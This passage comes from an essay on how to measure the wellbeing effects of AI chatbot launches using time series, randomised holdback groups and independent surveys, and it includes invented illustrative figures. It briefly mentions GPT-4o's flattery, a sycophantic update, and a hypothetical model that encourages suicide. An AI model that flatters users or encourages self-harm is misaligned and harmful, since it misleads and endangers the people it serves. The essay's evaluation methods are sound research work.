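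Change.org had been testing the tool on some users since April 2023, so the launch had no single date. Using October as the start would have put six months of partly AI-written petitions in the baseline and hidden some of the effect. The researchers left out the test period and compared the months before April with the weeks after the full launch. In the invented depression survey, a six-month gap would widen the margin on the first-year average only from 0.35 to 0.39 points, but the analysis would have to assume that the old trend continued for half a year longer.

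The excluded test months may have contained the best evidence, because companies usually run such tests, called A/B tests, by showing a feature to randomly chosen users. But the researchers worked from public web pages and didn't know which users had the tool, or how many, so they had to rely on one main comparison country, Australia. Australia held a national referendum in the month of the launch, which could have affected its petitions. The results were similar, though, when the researchers added New Zealand, India and China to the comparison.

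### How often do time series agree with trials?

Researchers can test the time series method on an intervention that a randomised trial has already evaluated. They ignore the trial's control group, forecast the treated group's outcomes from its earlier data, and check whether the resulting estimated effect matches the trial's.

In *A reanalysis of cluster randomized trials showed interrupted time-series studies were valuable*, Fretheim, Zhang and colleagues (2015) made nine comparisons between interrupted time series and cluster randomized results, using trials of changes in health care. The 95% intervals from the two methods overlapped in eight of them.

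Overlapping intervals are a lenient test of agreement. In a trial of special units for patients with chest pain at British hospitals, the trial analysis estimated that the units raised the share of patients admitted by 1.5 percentage points, while the time series estimated a fall of 5.2 points. These estimates count as agreeing because their intervals overlap, even though they have opposite signs. It isn't clear which is closer to the truth, because the trial analysis ignored trends within each period.

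The time series and trial results clearly disagreed in only one case, a trial that sent doctors short messages about diabetes care. The share of patients who met a blood sugar target had been falling and stopped falling when the messages began. In the time series, this looked like an effect of the messages, but the decline also stopped among patients whose doctors didn't receive them. Fretheim and colleagues could not find out why. Once they included the control group, the time series result matched the trial's.

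A larger failure of interrupted time series comes from Oregon, which held a lottery in 2008 for the chance to apply for Medicaid. The randomised comparison showed that Medicaid substantially increased visits to emergency departments. In *Testing the Validity of the Single Interrupted Time Series Design*, Baicker and Svoronos (2019) applied interrupted time series to the lottery winners alone and found a large, statistically significant fall in visits. They warn that the method may be less reliable for policies that affect a whole population than for changes at a single clinic, because more unrelated events can affect the results. This warning also applies to a national chatbot launch.

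Adding a comparison group makes interrupted time series much more accurate. *Internal and External Validity of the Comparative Interrupted Time-Series Design* combined 12 studies that used comparison groups and found an average bias between −0.01 and 0.042 standard deviations. All but one of the estimates were within 0.10 standard deviations of the benchmark. *Absolute and Relative Bias in Eight Common Observational Study Designs* (Zurovac, Cook and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 comparisons of trials with other methods, mostly in education. Bias was smallest when researchers had an earlier measurement of the outcome, a comparison group from the same area, and data on many background traits. Even then, the chance of being within 0.10 standard deviations of the trial result was 59% to 83% in the more cautious analysis.

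Facebook's estimated effect was 0.085, and the better chatbot trials suggest average effects of about 0.1 at most. An error of 0.10 could make an effect this small appear where there is none, or hide a real one completely, which is a strong reason to choose at random who waits.

### A rollout that researchers could measure

It is too late to do this for ChatGPT's original launch, but companies keep adding features. Suppose a company plans to add an AI companion to a chatbot that many people in the invented country already use. It could proceed as follows:

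1. Recruit a survey panel at least a year before the release. The panel should represent all adults, including those who don't use the chatbot, and answer the same questions in the same way every month. A university or statistics office should run it, so that people stay in the panel even if they close their accounts.

2. Publish the outcomes, the statistical model and the forecast before the release. For the depression survey, that might be 13.09% for the first year, plus or minus 0.61 points. The plan should also state how large a change would matter. Analysts then can't choose a convenient baseline afterwards, as they could with the US suicide rate.

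3. Test the forecast on placebo launch dates and publish the errors. Baicker and Svoronos also suggest having software search the series for its largest break, to see whether this matches the real date. If the series breaks at many other dates too, the forecast is not reliable enough to use alone.

4. Choose by lot which people or towns will wait, and publish how long. The company should also choose any early testers at random and record who they are.

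5. Release the feature on a fixed date and record which version each user has each day. The record should include changes to the model's instructions, like the ones OpenAI used to reduce GPT-4o's flattery.

6. Survey everyone on the same dates, including people who have stopped using the chatbot. Both groups should get the same payment, because unequal rewards may have caused the uneven dropout in the trial by Zhao and colleagues.

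7. Publish the results, then give the feature to the people who waited if it appears safe. If the feature caused the earlier difference, their wellbeing should now change in the same direction.

Steps 1 to 3 improve the population forecast, and the random delay provides a comparison that doesn't depend on it. Researchers could also check how well interrupted time series work for chatbots by comparing the two methods' estimates for the same outcome.

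Interviewing the same people repeatedly also saves money. In the earlier calculation, detecting a small rise in loneliness took 5,800 people before the launch and another 5,800 after it. If people's scores in the two surveys correlate at 0.7, interviewing 1,740 people twice gives the same precision. If 40% drop out, the panel would need about 2,900 recruits.

### Should individuals wait, or whole towns?

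A group of randomly chosen users who get a product later than others is called a holdback group. Assigning individuals gives the most precise estimate. When a company assigns whole towns, people in the same town resemble each other, so each extra answer adds less information. The loss depends on the number of respondents per town, m, and on the share of the variation in scores that lies between towns, known as the intraclass correlation (ICC):

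design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Dividing the number of respondents by the design effect gives the number of independent people they are worth. The table assumes 10,000 respondents, half of them with access, and an ICC of 0.01:

| What the company assigns at random | Design effect | Worth this many independent people | Smallest effect with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 1 | 10,000 | 0.06 SD |
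| 200 towns, 50 respondents each | 1.5 | 6,700 | 0.07 SD |
| 20 regions, 500 respondents each | 6.0 | 1,700 | 0.14 SD |

Using many small towns reduces precision only slightly, but using 20 large regions more than doubles the smallest detectable effect. Adjusting for pre-launch scores would improve all three figures.

Towns are worth the extra cost if the feature affects people who don't use it. Suppose it raises users' life satisfaction by 0.1 points and lowers everyone else's by 0.2, as in the first section's example. The company gives it to nobody in some towns and to a random half of the adults in others:

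| Average life satisfaction | With access | Without access |
|---|---|---|
| Towns where nobody has the feature | – | 7.0 |
| Towns where half the adults have it | 7.1 | 6.8 |

An ordinary holdback group within the second kind of town would show only the misleading benefit of 0.3 points. Comparing the two kinds of town shows the harm to people without access and the fall of 0.05 points in the overall average. This comparison works less well if people's friends mostly live outside their town.

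Researchers also have to allow for people who ignore their assignment. On Change.org, petition writers with access to the AI tool used it for an estimated half or slightly more of their petitions. If only half the people offered a companion use it, the average difference between the groups is half the effect on users, and the survey needs four times as many people as it would if everyone used it. Analysts should still compare everyone offered the feature with everyone who wasn't, because people who choose to use it may differ in other ways from those who don't. If some of the holdback group use a rival's companion, the difference shrinks further.

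A holdback group can only show the effect of what the company withholds from that group, so delaying a new model for some users can't show whether people would be better off without any chatbot.

### Is it fair to make people wait?

Companies often release products in stages anyway, and choosing the order at random seems no less fair than starting with Harvard, as Facebook did. Delaying a feature that helps people withholds that help, but nobody knows before the release whether it will help. A fix for a known danger, such as a model that encourages suicide, should still go to everyone immediately.

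People who get an update first face more risk than those who get it later, but a staged release exposes fewer people at first. Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion users, 10 in every 100,000 of whom go to hospital with psychosis in an ordinary month, and an update raises this to 11. If the company first gave the update to a random 1% of users, or 12 million people, the update would cause about 120 extra cases in a month, on top of the expected 1,200. Chance would rarely move the total by more than 70, so a company that could count hospital visits would detect the rise more than nine times in ten. Giving the update to everyone at once would cause 12,000 extra cases in the same month.

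Detecting changes in rarer outcomes requires far more people. The earlier example required 143,000 heavy users in each group to detect a 50% rise in their suicide risk over a year. If heavy users make up 1% of all users, a randomly chosen holdback group would have to contain about 14 million people. Few companies would keep that many customers on an old version for a year, but they could use their records to identify heavy users and randomly assign only those users to groups.

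Wilder and Zhou argue that because field experiments directly affect the people in them, researchers have a duty to design and analyse them well. By that standard, it would be hard to justify testing a companion chatbot on millions of people and measuring only how often they return. People who answer wellbeing surveys should know what the study is for and be able to leave. The plan should also set the level of harm that would stop the release early, and researchers should check for it with a method like PuLSE's that allows daily checks without increasing false alarms.

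People who know they are waiting for a feature may be disappointed and report lower wellbeing, which would make the feature look better than it is. A company can avoid this when it changes the model's tone, because it need not announce the change in advance, but it can hardly avoid it with a heavily advertised companion. Running and maintaining the old version also costs money, and the company may lose customers to rivals while they wait.

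### Who controls the data?

Outside researchers usually get less information than the company has, as with Change.org's test period. Braghieri and colleagues knew most colleges' access dates to within a couple of days, but the organisation that ran the health survey gave them data showing only the semester in which each college got access, to protect the colleges' privacy. This left them with four groups of colleges instead of hundreds of separate dates.

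For the main comparison, researchers only need to know which group each person was in, when that person had each version, and how they answered the surveys, so nobody has to read private conversations. With participants' consent, the company could send the group assignments and dates to a statistics office, which would match them with the surveys or with hospital records and publish only totals. The company then couldn't drop an inconvenient outcome or see anyone's medical history.

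Companies already do parts of this. OpenAI, for example, ran a randomised trial with MIT and a small test of the sycophantic GPT-4o update before releasing it. An ordinary product test can also measure wellbeing if the company chooses its testers at random and an independent group surveys them alongside other users. A regulator that wanted this evidence could require companies to keep a public record of release dates, register in advance which outcomes they will measure, and tell independent researchers which group each user was in.

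Timing matters because the chance to compare people with and without AI can disappear. By early 2026, Change.org no longer offered some home page visitors a way to start a petition without AI.
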